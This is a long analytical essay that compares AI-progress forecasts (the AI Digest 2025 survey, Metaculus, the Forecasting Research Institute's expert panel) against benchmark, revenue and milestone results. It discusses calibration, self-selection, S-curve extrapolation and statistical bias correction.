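The 40% forecast for FrontierMath came from a survey that AI Digest, a website of AI explainers and demonstrations, ran from 30 November 2024 to 20 January 2025. Its 421 respondents forecast several measures of AI at the end of 2025. Binksmith, Dean and Lifland (2025), in *AI 2025 Forecasts*, say they recruited through Twitter, a mailing list and their own networks. Half the respondents expected machines that do every cognitive task better and more cheaply than people by 2030, and Epoch AI reports that 90% expected them by 2040. Three-quarters gave more than a 10% chance that such machines would lead to an extremely bad outcome. Most of those who had worked on or studied AI had done so for five years or less. Such a group would be more likely than most to overestimate AI progress.

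| Measure | Figure when the survey ran | Median forecast for end of 2025 | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| RE-Bench (machine learning research problems; 1 is an expert's reference solution) | 0.61 | 1.1 | 1.13 |
| SWE-bench Verified (fixing real software bugs) | 55%, or 71.7% after o3 | 88% | 80.9% |
| Cybench (hacking competition tasks) | 35% | 62% | 82% |
| OSWorld (everyday computer tasks) | 24.5% | 60% | 72.6% |
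| FrontierMath (very hard mathematics problems) | 2%, or 24% after o3 | 40% | 40.7% |
| Combined annualised revenue of OpenAI, Anthropic and xAI | $4.7 billion | $16 billion | $30.4 billion |
| Americans naming computers or technology as the country's top problem | About 0.4% | 2% | 0.625% |

Four of the five benchmark results were above the median forecast, two of them barely. On the four benchmarks scored in percentages, results averaged 6.6 points higher than forecast, but only 2 points higher without Cybench. These forecasts therefore underestimated progress slightly at most, and the five results are not independent evidence because scores on these benchmarks tend to rise together.

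The combined FrontierMath forecast of 40% was accurate because it mixed early answers that tended to be too low with later ones that tended to be too high. OpenAI announced its o3 model while the survey was open, and the model's reported score of about 24% was far above the old record of 2%. The median forecast was about 30 points too low among people who answered before the announcement and about 10 points too high among those who answered afterwards. According to the AI Futures Project's *Forecast how AI will progress in 2026*, 138 of the 413 ranked forecasters answered before the announcement and 275 after it.

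Several other misses also came partly from poor information about what AI could already do. The organisers told respondents that the Cybench record was 35%, unaware that a US government institute had already measured 45%. Adding the median forecast gain of 27 points to the correct starting figure would have given 72% and halved the error. On SWE-bench Verified, the starting figure was too high. The 71.7% reported for o3 came from a test that allowed five attempts at each problem, but the survey counted only single attempts, and the best eligible score that December was 62%. On FrontierMath, OpenAI's own test of o3 gave about 24%, while Epoch AI later measured 18.7% and used its own tests to decide the final result.

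Two of the results are also uncertain. The RE-Bench score covers only five of the seven tasks, and it comes from Gemini 3 Pro because nobody had tested two other leading models on the benchmark. OSWorld's maintainers changed most of its tasks in July 2025, so the final score isn't strictly comparable with the starting one.

The survey also asked whether OpenAI would raise its ratings of how dangerous its models were. The median forecasts were 60% for cybersecurity, 65% for the ability to act autonomously and 30% for help with chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapons. Epoch AI counts all three as having happened. If the events were independent and the forecasts calibrated, all three would happen 12% of the time. But OpenAI replaced its rating system in April 2025, and Binksmith and colleagues wrote the next month that the weapons question would resolve as ambiguous. If that question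 is excluded, the same calculation gives a 39% chance that the other two would both happen, so the result is no evidence of bias.

### Were the ranges too narrow?

Respondents could add a range they were 80% sure would contain the result, and about a third did so on each question. Epoch AI published the share of these ranges that contained the result.

| Question | Share of 80% ranges containing the result |
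|---|---|
| SWE-bench Verified | 87.0% |
| RE-Bench | 86.6% |
| OSWorld | 85.8% |
| FrontierMath | 76.5% |
| Public concern | 73.0% |
| Cybench | 70.0% |
| Company revenue | 57.7% |

About 77% of the ranges contained the result across all seven questions, and 81% did on the benchmarks alone, almost exactly the share that should have. The Metaculus crowd did much worse on numeric questions in 2021, when only two of 16 outcomes fell in the middle half of its forecasts. The comparison is loose, because these ranges came from individuals rather than a crowd, and people who give a range may be more careful than those who don't. There were also only seven outcomes, however many people forecast them. Still, the ranges show little sign of general overconfidence and failed badly only on revenue.

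Forecasters who expected human-level AI by 2030 scored slightly lower on these questions than the others, but the difference was well within what chance could produce. Three staff members of the AI Futures Project, whose scenario *AI 2027* describes a very fast takeoff, came 10th, 16th and 41st. They had agreed to share their names, so colleagues who did worse may be missing. All three did worst on questions where they overestimated AI performance, either SWE-bench Verified or RE-Bench.

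### Metaculus on the same questions

Metaculus also hosted the survey's questions, so readers can compare its crowd directly with the survey's respondents. The forecasts below are from Metaculus' *AI 2025 Forecasting Survey* as of February 2025.

| Measure | Metaculus forecasters | Metaculus median | Survey median | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| RE-Bench | 12 | 1.25 | 1.1 | 1.13 |
| SWE-bench Verified | 12 | 89.3% | 88% | 80.9% |
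| Cybench | 8 | 70.3% | 62% | 82% |
| OSWorld | 10 | 70.8% | 60% | 72.6% |
| FrontierMath | 15 | 65.7% | 40% | 40.7% |
| Company revenue | 8 | $16.3 billion | $16 billion | $30.4 billion |

The Metaculus crowd predicted more progress than the survey's respondents on every question. It overestimated progress on three questions and underestimated it on three, so it was not consistently optimistic or pessimistic. Its largest benchmark error was a 25-point overestimate on FrontierMath. On the four benchmarks scored in percentages, its average absolute error was about 12 points, compared with 10 for the survey.

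Part of the gap between the two crowds is due to timing. Everyone forecasting on Metaculus in February knew about o3, while a third of the survey's respondents had answered before it was announced. After the announcement, the survey's median for FrontierMath was also too high, at roughly 50%.

With so few forecasters, the error depends heavily on which date's forecast is scored. When five people had answered Metaculus' *What will be the best performance on SWE-bench Verified*, their median was 79.8%, about one percentage point below the eventual result. By February, with 12 forecasters, the median was more than eight points too high.

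The two underestimates look less serious in early forecasts with published quartiles, because both results were only slightly above the upper quartile. For Metaculus' *What will be the best score on Cybench by December 31st 2025?* (2024), the lower and upper quartiles were 59.3% and 80%, and the result was 82%. For Metaculus' *What will be the sum of OpenAI, Anthropic, and xAI's publicly reported* (2024), they were $8.7 billion and $29.8 billion, and the result was $30.4 billion, at about the 76th percentile.

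The crowd's later estimates were far closer to the results, but they were made too late to test foresight. By August 2025, the Metaculus median for revenue was $29.9 billion. The last estimate on Metaculus' *What will be the best performance on FrontierMath by December 31st 2025?* was 42.4%, and its last estimates for Cybench and SWE-bench Verified were also within a percentage point of the results.

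A student AI safety group at Harvard used Metaculus for its own forecasts in February 2025, and it also made errors in both directions. Its forecasts of how well AI would fix software bugs were too high. On Metaculus' *What will be the best performance on SWE-bench Verified* (2025), the median of ten people's forecasts was 94.2% and the lower quartile was 90.5%, but the result was 80.9%. The group also underestimated how much customers would pay for AI. On Metaculus' *What will be the sum of OpenAI, Anthropic, and xAI's publicly reported* (2025), the median of nine people's forecasts was $18.2 billion, and the result was above the upper quartile of $26.2 billion.

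### The Longitudinal Expert AI Panel

The Forecasting Research Institute, which ran the 2022 tournament, set up a larger and more carefully chosen panel in June 2025. Its 339 experts answer questions every month and include highly cited computer scientists, economists, technical staff at AI companies and policy researchers (Murphy, Rosenberg and colleagues, *The Longitudinal Expert AI Panel*, 2025). The institute also surveys superforecasters and members of the public. The second round had 277 experts, 58 superforecasters and 1,022 members of the public (Forecasting Research Institute, *Wave 2*, 2025). Forecasters' pay depends partly on accuracy, and the median expert spent 44 minutes on each of the first three surveys.

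Experts expected faster progress than the public on most questions. Their median forecast for FrontierMath in 2030 was 75%, compared with the public's 50%. They also expected generative AI to assist with 18% of American work hours by then, while the public expected 10%. Superforecasters mostly agreed with the experts but expected slightly slower progress. Forecasts barely differed among the four kinds of expert, including AI company staff.

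| Forecast | Median | Result so far |
|---|---|---|
| FrontierMath by 2030 | Experts 75%, public 50% | 94% by September 2026 |
| LiveCodeBench Pro (Hard), a set of difficult programming problems, in 2026 | Experts 14% | At least 33% |
| METR's 80% time horizon at the end of 2026 | Superforecasters 3.5 hours, experts 3.4, public 3 | 3.1 hours by May 2026 |
| Share of work assisted by AI at the end of 2025 | About 4% | 5.7% |
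| Annualised revenue of OpenAI and Anthropic at the end of 2026 | Superforecasters $90 billion | $100 billion by July 2026 |

(The results for FrontierMath, work and revenue, and the last two forecasts, come from Todd, who is a member of the panel.)

The FrontierMath forecast is the clearest miss, because AI passed the experts' figure for 2030 about four years early. Only 23% of the experts had a median forecast of at least 90% by 2030. In August 2025, Todd forecast a score of 32% by the end of 2026, higher than most of the experts did, but AI had reached about 40% by the end of 2025.

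On the same benchmark, the AI Digest respondents were almost exactly right about the end of 2025, the small Metaculus crowd expected far too much, and the panel expected too little, even though it answered months later than the other two. Accuracy seems to depend at least as much on who is in the crowd as on what they are forecasting.

The Forecasting Research Institute's *What Experts and Superforecasters Think About the Future of AI Research* reports that the median expert expected a score of 14% on LiveCodeBench Pro's hard set in 2026 and 33% by the end of 2030. Soon after the survey closed on 20 December 2025, OpenAI's GPT-5.2 scored 33%, so the 2026 result would be at least that high. The hard set had only 15 problems, so the 2026 forecast amounts to about two correct answers and GPT-5.2's score to five. (Todd gives 53% by the end of 2025, which would be eight.) A reader pointed out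 that the four leading models at the time of the survey had each solved one problem, but had solved three different ones between them. GPT-5.2 added only two to that total. The experts' forecast was clearly too low, but the jump in ability may have been smaller than the scores suggest.

METR, a group that evaluates AI models, measures the longest software tasks a model can complete at a given success rate, with length defined as the time a human expert would need. The record at 80% success was 1.5 hours when the panel began forecasting on 20 April 2026. The Forecasting Research Institute's *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* (2026) notes that on 8 May, three days before the survey closed, METR published a figure of 3 hours and 6 minutes for a preview of Anthropic's Mythos. Most of the growth that experts expected by December had happened in under three weeks. In October,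 Todd considered a personal forecast of 6 hours to be on track. If that forecast is right, all three groups' medians would be far too low.

The result on work is weaker evidence than it looks because forecasters started from a poor figure. Based on an early version of a study, the institute told them that generative AI assisted with 2% of work hours. The study's later version gives a range of 1.6% to 6.6% for November 2024, with a midpoint of 4.1%. Forecasters who said 4% were expecting use to double. If the midpoint is right, use rose by about 40%, from 4.1% to 5.7%, so they overestimated the growth and underestimated only the level.

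In a survey published in February 2026, the median superforecaster expected AI to beat superforecasters on ForecastBench by 2028, earlier than the panel's other groups did. Good Judgment, the company that supplies the superforecasters, objects in *What Superforecasters Actually Said About ForecastBench* that the full report gives a very different picture from the Forecasting Research Institute's summary. The institute reports in *AI models have likely reached parity with superforecasters on ForecastBench* that several systems have since probably matched superforecasters. Parity would not fulfil the forecast, but 2028 now looks late.

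Scoring these forecasts before their deadlines distorts the tally in much the same way as counting only resolved date questions. An auditor can record a forecast for the end of 2026 as too low as soon as AI passes it, but can't record one as too high until the year is over. Of Todd's five formal forecasts, the two clear misses were both too low, while the one that looked too high, $225 billion for AI companies' revenue at the end of 2026, was still open. The FrontierMath miss was so large that early scoring can't easily explain it, but the count of misses in each direction means little until 2027.

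### Does the revenue result survive the accounting?

The AI Digest survey's revenue forecast of $16 billion was little more than half the actual figure. Some of the error came from the outdated starting figure of $4.7 billion, which used OpenAI's revenue from August 2024. Epoch AI later put the true total at the end of that year at around $6.4 billion. Respondents expected revenue to grow about 3.4 times, and the same growth from $6.4 billion would have given $21.8 billion, removing about 40% of the error. The rest came from underestimating growth, since revenue actually grew about 4.8 times.

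The companies also count revenue differently. When customers buy access through a cloud provider, OpenAI records only its share of the sale, while Anthropic records the full price, as Epoch AI's *An update on AI's most important number* explains. The difference inflates Anthropic's figure relative to OpenAI's. But the $16 billion forecast would have been right only if nearly half of the reported $30.4 billion were an effect of accounting.

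Accounting matters more for the superforecasters' forecast of $90 billion at the end of 2026, because Todd's total for July was only $10 billion higher. Counting Anthropic's cloud sales the way OpenAI counts its own could erase that difference, but the companies still had five months to grow before the end of the year.

Even *AI 2027* underestimated revenue. It had the largest AI company earning $38 billion a year in September 2026, but Todd puts Anthropic's figure for that month at around $65 billion. Going by the companies' reported figures, revenue is the only outcome that every crowd discussed here underestimated, although it is a single trend and the forecasts share much of the same history.

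### A famous open problem in mathematics

A December 2024 survey asked over 1,000 AI researchers who had published at leading conferences when AI would solve a famous open problem in mathematics, such as a Millennium Prize problem. Todd gives their median answer as about 2054. In September 2026, about 28 years earlier than that, OpenAI published a solution, found by AI, to the Navier–Stokes problem, a Millennium Prize problem about the equations of fluid flow.

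The panel did only slightly better. In August and September 2025, its median expert gave a 60% chance that AI would solve or substantially help solve such a problem by 2040. A quarter of the experts gave a chance above 81%, and another quarter gave one below 30%. Todd gave a 7% chance of a solution by the end of 2027.

How surprising the result is depends on how much probability the forecasters put on early dates, since a median of 2054 still allows for 2026. If they thought the chance was the same every year, that median implies about a 4% chance of a solution by September 2026, and the panel's 60% by 2040 implies about 6% over the year after its survey. These figures are rough, but either would mean that the forecast greatly underestimated progress.

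People now discuss this milestone, like the Putnam Competition, because AI reached it, so a fair assessment of the researchers' forecasts would have to include every milestone in their survey.

The change was sudden enough that forecasts made shortly before it could look slightly too high. In *How many problems solved by AI will the official FrontierMath Open Problems*, Metaculus asked how many problems on a list of unsolved problems would be marked as solved by AI on 1 May 2026. The 118 forecasters gave a 29.3% chance to exactly two and 8.1% to more than two. The result was one or none. By October, according to Todd, AI had solved hundreds of important open problems.

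### Slower change in the wider world

Todd reports no large effect of AI on GDP or employment by October 2026, and most forecasters had expected none. Because they were right, this isn't evidence that they overestimated AI, but it does mean that their errors on benchmarks and revenue did not extend to everything AI might affect. The panel's questions on the number of white-collar, blue-collar and service jobs will be a better test, but the first of them covers the period up to January 2028.

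Respondents to the AI Digest survey overestimated public concern. They expected the share of Americans naming computers or technology as the country's most important problem to rise four- or fivefold, but it rose by roughly half. They misjudged voters, who can ignore a technology that is advancing quickly. Epoch AI suspects that many people simply picked a small round number.

People who forecast very fast progress also sometimes overestimated it. Overall, events have moved 70% to 90% as quickly as *AI 2027* predicted, although its revenue forecast was too low. On the 2024 Metaculus question *When will models hit 90% on SWE-Bench (Verified Version)*, the median forecast from 15 people was 7 January 2026, but the record was still nine percentage points short at the end of December 2025.

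### The panel's dates for general AI

The panel's longest-range forecasts can't be scored yet. In spring 2026, the Forecasting Research Institute asked when most panelists would agree that artificial general intelligence (AGI) exists. It defined AGI as a commercially available system that outperforms 90th-percentile professionals in every mainly non-physical occupation, at no more than five times the cost of human labour. The median expert gave an 80% chance of this agreement before 2100 and, if it happens, a median date of 2050. Superforecasters gave a median date of 2047.

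These dates leave out the 20% chance that it doesn't happen this century. With that chance included, the experts' even-odds date would be about 2057, if their probability is spread evenly between their median and their upper quartile of 2065. That is decades later than Metaculus's date of 2030 for a system that must also assemble a model car. The definitions differ too much for the gap to measure either crowd's bias, and the panel's question requires both a capable machine and agreement from a majority of experts.

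*Explaining a subtle but important error in the LEAP survey* points out that the survey asked experts what percentage of panelists would choose the word "rapid" in 2030. Murphy and colleagues report the average answer, 23%, as the chance that the average expert gives to "rapid" progress by 2030. But an expert who was certain that progress would be moderate, and who thought 23% of colleagues would call it rapid, would also have answered 23%.

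In 2025 and 2026, the institute asked its panel how large AI's impact would be by 2040, on a ten-point scale where 8 is comparable to electricity and 9 to agriculture. Among people who answered both times, the experts' average rose from 7.86 to 8.06 and the superforecasters' from 7.50 to 7.89. Superforecasters also expected AI to manage eight-hour software tasks by 2028, and experts by 2030, so the superforecasters no longer expect slower progress than the experts on every question.

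## Possible causes of bias and attempts to correct it

Forecasters have made errors about AI in both directions, so no single cause is likely to explain them all. Correcting for past errors only works if their causes also affect the next forecast.

### Who answers, and what the questions describe

People who believe that AI is advancing fast have more reason to answer questions about it. If they are wrong, a crowd made up mostly of them will overestimate progress. The effect on the median can be modest, however. Suppose people's estimates of a benchmark score form a bell curve centred on the right answer, 50, with a standard deviation of 10. If those above 50 are three times as likely to take part as those below, the crowd's median rises only to 54.3.

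In the AI Digest survey, Epoch AI found that people who expected human-level AI by 2030 tended to forecast higher benchmark scores. Their forecasts were not significantly less accurate, however, and even they greatly underestimated revenue. Self-selection makes a crowd expect more than other people would, but this leads to overestimates only if other people would have been about right.

Forecasters who expect general AI to be far off don't always predict low benchmark scores. Epoch AI says that Eli Lifland and Ege Erdil, a co-founder of the AI company Mechanize, disagree about dates largely because they disagree about how informative benchmarks are.

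Even the lower quartile of the Metaculus forecast for FrontierMath in February 2025, 52%, was well above the result of 40.7%. Self-selection could explain the overestimate, since enthusiasts may have been more likely to answer. Overreaction to the news about o3, which also affected the survey's later respondents, could explain it equally well.

Question wording may also raise forecasts. A detailed description of an event can make it seem likelier than it is, so forecasters would put too much probability on Yes. Numeric questions name no event, so the effect on them would be small. This is consistent with Dillon's audit, in which fewer of the yes-or-no events happened than the crowd predicted, while numeric outcomes fell evenly above and below the crowd's medians.

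Spiro found the same bias in language models. Three models answered 568 resolved yes-or-no questions from Metaculus on all subjects, and their probabilities averaged 7, 12 and 14 percentage points too high. Self-selection cannot explain this result. The models may have learned the bias from human writing, or the questions may produce it.

Human forecasters' lean towards Yes varied by subject. Before ChatGPT, the Metaculus crowd's forecasts averaged 13 points too high on questions about society but were about right on economics and health. Across the four subjects other than technology, the average error fell from about 6 points before ChatGPT to about 1 point afterwards. The change on technology questions was 33 points, so a general fading of the lean would explain little of it.

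Forecasters can also overestimate progress by forgetting that somebody has to produce the result. Suppose AI has an 80% chance of gaining an ability by a deadline and, if it does, there is a 75% chance that someone runs the required test and publishes the score. The right forecast is 60%, but a forecaster who considers only ability will say 80%. Dillon found questions that failed for this reason, and the long-unbeaten score on Montezuma's Revenge may be another case.

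Some forecasters overcorrect for this problem. In the AI Digest survey, many of those who explained their Cybench forecasts thought labs would avoid reporting high scores on a hacking benchmark because such scores would invite scrutiny. The median forecast was 62%, but the result was 82%, which came from a lab's test of its own model. Ajeya Cotra, an AI forecasting researcher who came third in the survey, notes on the blog Planned Obsolescence that Anthropic had set up 39 of the 40 tasks and that its model Claude Opus 4.5 solved 32 of those 39.

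Respondents made a similar argument about OpenAI's danger rating for weapons, which they gave a 30% chance of rising. Epoch AI doubts that this was the main reason for the low figure, since OpenAI had the same incentive on cybersecurity, where the forecast was 60%. It thinks the figure was low mostly because respondents underestimated how much a model could help people without expertise.

### Politics, trends and S-curves

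Todd reports that superforecasters underestimated recent AI progress more than AI experts did, and notes that their strong record is in geopolitics. On many political questions, the safest forecast is that little will change before the deadline. Forecasters who assume the same about AI will underestimate progress. The 2022 tournament fits this explanation, because superforecasters gave all four AI results lower probabilities than experts did.

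Other evidence counts against a fixed bias. The same superforecasters expected too much of climate technology, and by spring 2026 their forecast for the length of software tasks that AI could complete was slightly above the experts'. The Metaculus crowd showed no fixed bias on geopolitics either. According to Spiro's figures, its forecasts were 7 points too high before ChatGPT and 6 or 7 points too low afterwards, though the later figure is based on only 19 questions.

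Todd gives a more specific reason for forecasting too little progress in early 2025. AI had been improving faster since 2024, and nobody knew whether the new pace would last. Todd's forecasts were often halfway between the fast trend and the older, slower one, but the fast trend continued.

Suppose a measure of AI ability used to double every year and now doubles every six months. Over the next 18 months, the old trend multiplies it by 2.8 and the new one by 8. A forecast halfway between the two growth rates multiplies it by 4.8. That is about 40% too low if the fast trend continues and about 70% too high if the slow one returns. If both are equally likely, the compromise is reasonable, and a miss doesn't show the method was bad. But everyone who compromised this way was too low on many measures at once, which is one way forecasts on different questions can share an error.

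The same compromise would have helped in 2021. Metaculus forecasters expected the exponential growth in AI papers to continue, and it slowed.

The survey's revenue forecasts also relied on a growth rate that proved too low. Epoch AI found that many respondents who gave reasons extrapolated growth of two to three times a year. Misreading the question seems to have mattered less. Of 33 written explanations, nine clearly used annualised revenue, as the question asked, and only two clearly used revenue for the full year.

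Benchmarks cause a further problem because scores usually follow an S-shaped curve, rising slowly at first, fastest in the middle and slowly again near the top. On the standard version of this curve, the odds of a correct answer, p/(1 − p), grow by the same factor over equal periods. When a score rises from 2% to 4%, the odds rise from 0.0204 to 0.0417, a factor of 2.04. The same factor raises a score of 10% to 18.5%, because the odds rise from 0.111 to 0.227.

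A rise from 2% to 4% is therefore about as large a step as a rise from 10% to 20%. Todd admits he treated it as more like a rise from 10% to 12%. Doubling a low score roughly doubles the odds, because the score and the odds are then almost equal. This doesn't hold for higher scores, where doubling the odds raises a score of 80% only to 89%.

The table shows a hypothetical benchmark whose odds grow by this factor every quarter. The forecaster always expects the next quarter's gain to equal the last one.

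| Quarter | Score | Forecast made one quarter earlier | Forecast minus score, in points |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 2.0% | | |
| 1 | 4.0% | | |
| 2 | 7.8% | 6.0% | −1.8 |
| 3 | 14.8% | 11.7% | −3.1 |
| 4 | 26.2% | 21.8% | −4.4 |
| 5 | 42.0% | 37.6% | −4.4 |
| 6 | 59.6% | 57.8% | −1.8 |
| 7 | 75.1% | 77.3% | +2.2 |
| 8 | 86.0% | 90.6% | +4.5 |
| 9 | 92.6% | 97.0% | +4.3 |

The errors are much larger over longer periods. A straight line projected at quarter 1 gives a score of 12% a year later, but the actual score is 42%. Straight-line projection makes forecasts too low on new, hard benchmarks and too high on those that AI has nearly solved.

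The median forecast for SWE-bench Verified was 88%, but the result was 80.9%. Some respondents argued that scores rise quickly on the steep part of the S-curve. That is generally true, but the curve is steepest at 50%, and the benchmark was already past that point when the survey ran. The survey showed most respondents a starting score of 71.7%, while the best eligible score was really 62%. Rising from 71.7% to 88% multiplies the odds by 2.9, and the same increase in odds from 62% gives 82.5%, close to the actual result. So respondents seem to have judged the pace about right but started from the wrong score, although some of them were working from an even older figure of 55%.

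Forecasters sometimes overlook a benchmark's ceiling. Epoch AI estimates that the highest possible average score on RE-Bench is about 1.82, but some respondents forecast higher scores. Analyses suggest that 5% to 10% of the problems in SWE-bench Verified are faulty, so a forecast of 88% allowed for few failures on the valid problems.

### Do forecasters copy language models?

If many forecasters consult AI models that make the same mistakes, the crowd can make them too. The three models in Spiro's study came from OpenAI, Anthropic and Google, but their errors had an average correlation of 0.77. By the formula for effective sample size, consulting all three gives about as much information as consulting 1.2 independent ones. On technology questions their forecasts averaged 25 points too high, so a crowd that copied them would probably forecast too high as well.

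Spiro tested whether forecasters had copied the models' answers, using 179 questions that were open both before and after ChatGPT came out. Between the last community prediction before November 2022 and the first one after 1 February 2023, the crowd moved slightly towards the models' answers. But those answers also tended to point towards what eventually happened, and the crowd would have moved that way anyway as news arrived. After adjusting for this, Spiro found that the crowd moved 2.3 points towards the models' answer for every 100 points between that answer and its old forecast. The 95% interval runs from −2.7 to 7.3 points, so the study found no clear sign of copying.

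The study would probably have missed a small effect, since it had only a 23% chance of detecting one of the size it measured. Its timing is a bigger weakness, because the models came out in 2024 or later and no one could have consulted them in February 2023. At most, the study tested whether forecasters had copied earlier models with similar errors.

*AI forecasting in 2026*, a summary of Metaculus's research on forecasting bots, says that human forecasters, including Metaculus's paid Pros, now use language models. It also cites an experiment with 991 people in which an AI assistant made forecasts 24% to 28% more accurate. Language models could therefore improve individual forecasts while leading more forecasters to make the same errors.

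### Shifting a forecast by the size of past errors

Suppose the 20 invented questions with a mean percentile of 0.65 were all about benchmarks. The same crowd now forecasts the score on a new benchmark as a normal distribution with a mean of 60 and a standard deviation of 10. An analyst wants to know how far to raise that forecast.

Assume that the crowd's ranges have the right width but are always d standard deviations too low. The mean percentile is then

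Φ(d/√2),

where Φ(z) is the share of a standard bell curve that lies below z. Setting this equal to 0.65 gives d = 0.545. The correction is therefore about 5.4 points, and the new forecast is 65.4.

The new median should be higher than 63.9, the 65th percentile of the crowd's forecast, because with a constant shift of this size the median outcome falls at the crowd's 71st percentile. The mean percentile is lower, at 0.65, because outcomes far below the forecast can lower the average a lot, but no outcome can score more than 1.

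The sampling error is large. If the 20 questions were independent, the 95% interval for the corrected forecast is 60.8 to 70.8. If their percentiles had an average correlation of 0.1, the interval is 57.7 to 75.6, and the right correction might be downwards.

The possible gain is also modest. Correcting for the lean reduces the typical error (the root mean square) from 11.4 points to 10 if the lean is real and persists, but raises it from 10 points to 11.4 if the lean has disappeared. The correction helps only if the true lean is more than about 2.7 points, which is half the size of the shift.

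A cautious analyst would therefore apply only part of the correction. Suppose sets of questions like this one usually lean about 0.3 standard deviations in either direction, a figure based on judgment rather than measurement. The best estimate of the shift is then about three points if the questions were independent and about two if their correlation was 0.1.

On yes-or-no questions, the usual method is Platt scaling, which replaces the odds of a forecast with

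A × (odds)^b.

Changing A moves every forecast in the same direction, which corrects forecasts that are consistently too high or too low. With A = 0.6 and b = 1, a forecast of 50% becomes 37.5% and one of 80% becomes 71%. Changing b moves forecasts towards or away from 50%, which corrects overconfidence or excessive caution. *AI forecasting in 2026* reports that Platt scaling improved the Brier score of Metaculus's bots by 0.016 on yes-or-no questions. This improvement is statistically significant but small, and it was measured across bots' forecasts on all subjects, not just AI.

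The method gives almost no guidance when there are few questions. Prieto fitted a similar curve, without the factor A, to the 23 yes-or-no questions in Metaculus's earlier AI series. The best estimate of b was about 2, but the 95% interval ran from 1 to about 7. A forecast of 70% should stay at 70% if b is 1, rise to 85% if b is 2, and rise to 99.7% if b is 7.

The old Metaculus prediction was a built-in correction of this kind. Metaculus found that the correction improved the crowd's score on yes-or-no questions about AI but worsened it on numeric ones.

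### Whether forecasters would learn

In their August 2023 exchange, Mühlbacher also asked Prieto how likely the crowd was to underestimate a similar number of new benchmark questions. Prieto gave no number for the future, and the earlier 80% confidence applied only to the past. Prieto thought the tendency to underestimate might disappear because AI slowed down, which Prieto would not bet on, or because forecasters had learned to expect more progress. Prieto wrote that this learning "has certainly happened to me!"

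On 8 August, Mühlbacher announced a Metaculus question on the subject. Forecasters had to predict the average percentile at which future benchmark outcomes would fall in the community prediction. An answer below 0.5 meant the crowd would start to overestimate progress, for example by overreacting to Prieto's post.

The question is unusual because forecasters can change the answer. Anyone who expects a mean of 0.6 believes that the crowd's benchmark forecasts are too low, and can earn points by entering higher ones. If enough people do so, the mean falls back towards 0.5. If the crowd predicts 0.6 but leaves its benchmark forecasts unchanged, its predictions are inconsistent. Mühlbacher reminded users to update their benchmark forecasts if the crowd's answer to the new question was far from 0.5.

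The result of such a test is also hard to interpret, because a mean near 0.5 could come from forecasters who had learned or from a crowd that never had a lasting lean and was only surprised in 2021. Partial learning is difficult to detect. The tournament's 32 benchmark questions had a mean of 0.63. If forecasters halved that lean, the mean would be 0.565, and a new set of 32 independent questions would have only about a one in four chance of showing a significant lean.

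Later results suggest that the earlier bias did not continue unchanged. Metaculus forecasts were close on two benchmarks in 2023, and its small crowds in early 2025 were too high on three of six AI measures and too low on the other three. Correcting for the earlier bias could have made the FrontierMath forecast worse. A mean percentile of 0.63 implies a shift of about 0.47 standard deviations, which would have raised the February 2025 forecast from 65.7% to about 75%, further from the result of 40.7%.

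A more encouraging case is Todd, who reports correcting the two mistakes about trends and S-curves by the end of 2025 and making more accurate forecasts afterwards. This is one person's account of a few forecasts, but fixing a faulty method has an advantage over adding a fixed number of points, which moves every forecast in the same direction. The S-curve rule raises forecasts for new benchmarks and lowers them for nearly solved ones.

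A correction also has to suit the forecaster. Todd's rule of thumb is that what AI company leaders predict for six months ahead will happen in six to 18 months. Applying the same delay to superforecasters, who already expected too little progress, would have made their forecasts worse.

### When a benchmark correction misleads

Prieto's results suggested a simple rule of expecting more progress on benchmarks and less in the wider world. Many people in AI hold a similar view. Epoch AI quotes the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel, who wrote that models get more useful "at the rate the long timelines people predict".

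Cotra's forecasts for 2025 were too high on every benchmark except FrontierMath and too low on AI companies' annualised revenue, which they put at about $17 billion when it reached about $30.5 billion. Cotra calls this the reverse of the conventional wisdom, and recalls making the conventional errors in earlier years. Correcting these forecasts for the conventional errors, by raising the benchmark scores and lowering the revenue, would have made nearly all of them worse.

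Cotra's forecast for December 2026 shows how hard it is to learn from an earlier error. Cotra predicted that the three companies' combined annualised revenue would reach $110 billion and described this as roughly a fivefold rise. But $110 billion is only 3.6 times the starting figure of $30.5 billion, and a fivefold rise would be about $150 billion. According to Todd, OpenAI and Anthropic alone had reached $100 billion by July.

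Using the benchmark correction on economic questions can be just as harmful. Raising the prize tournament's forecast of Alphabet's market value by 0.47 standard deviations would have moved it from $1.84 trillion to about $2.1 trillion, twice what the company turned out to be worth. A share price depends on interest rates and investors' mood as well as on AI, and a company's revenue depends on what customers will pay. An analyst who knows only that benchmark scores beat expectations can't predict those other factors.

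Correcting the date for general AI is even harder to justify. The tournament's benchmark forecasts showed a strong lean a few months ahead but none almost two years ahead, and the Metaculus date of April 2030 is more than three years away. If an analyst nevertheless assumed that AI will advance 25% faster than the crowd thinks, and shortened the remaining wait in proportion, the date would move to about August 2029.

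That calculation assumes that every requirement will be met sooner, but one system has to meet all of them, so the date depends on whichever takes longest. If that is assembling the model car, faster progress on exams and programming doesn't move the date unless it also speeds up robotics. And if a statement from the developers settles the question, the date depends on when they choose to make one, which forecasters can't predict from a record of benchmark errors.
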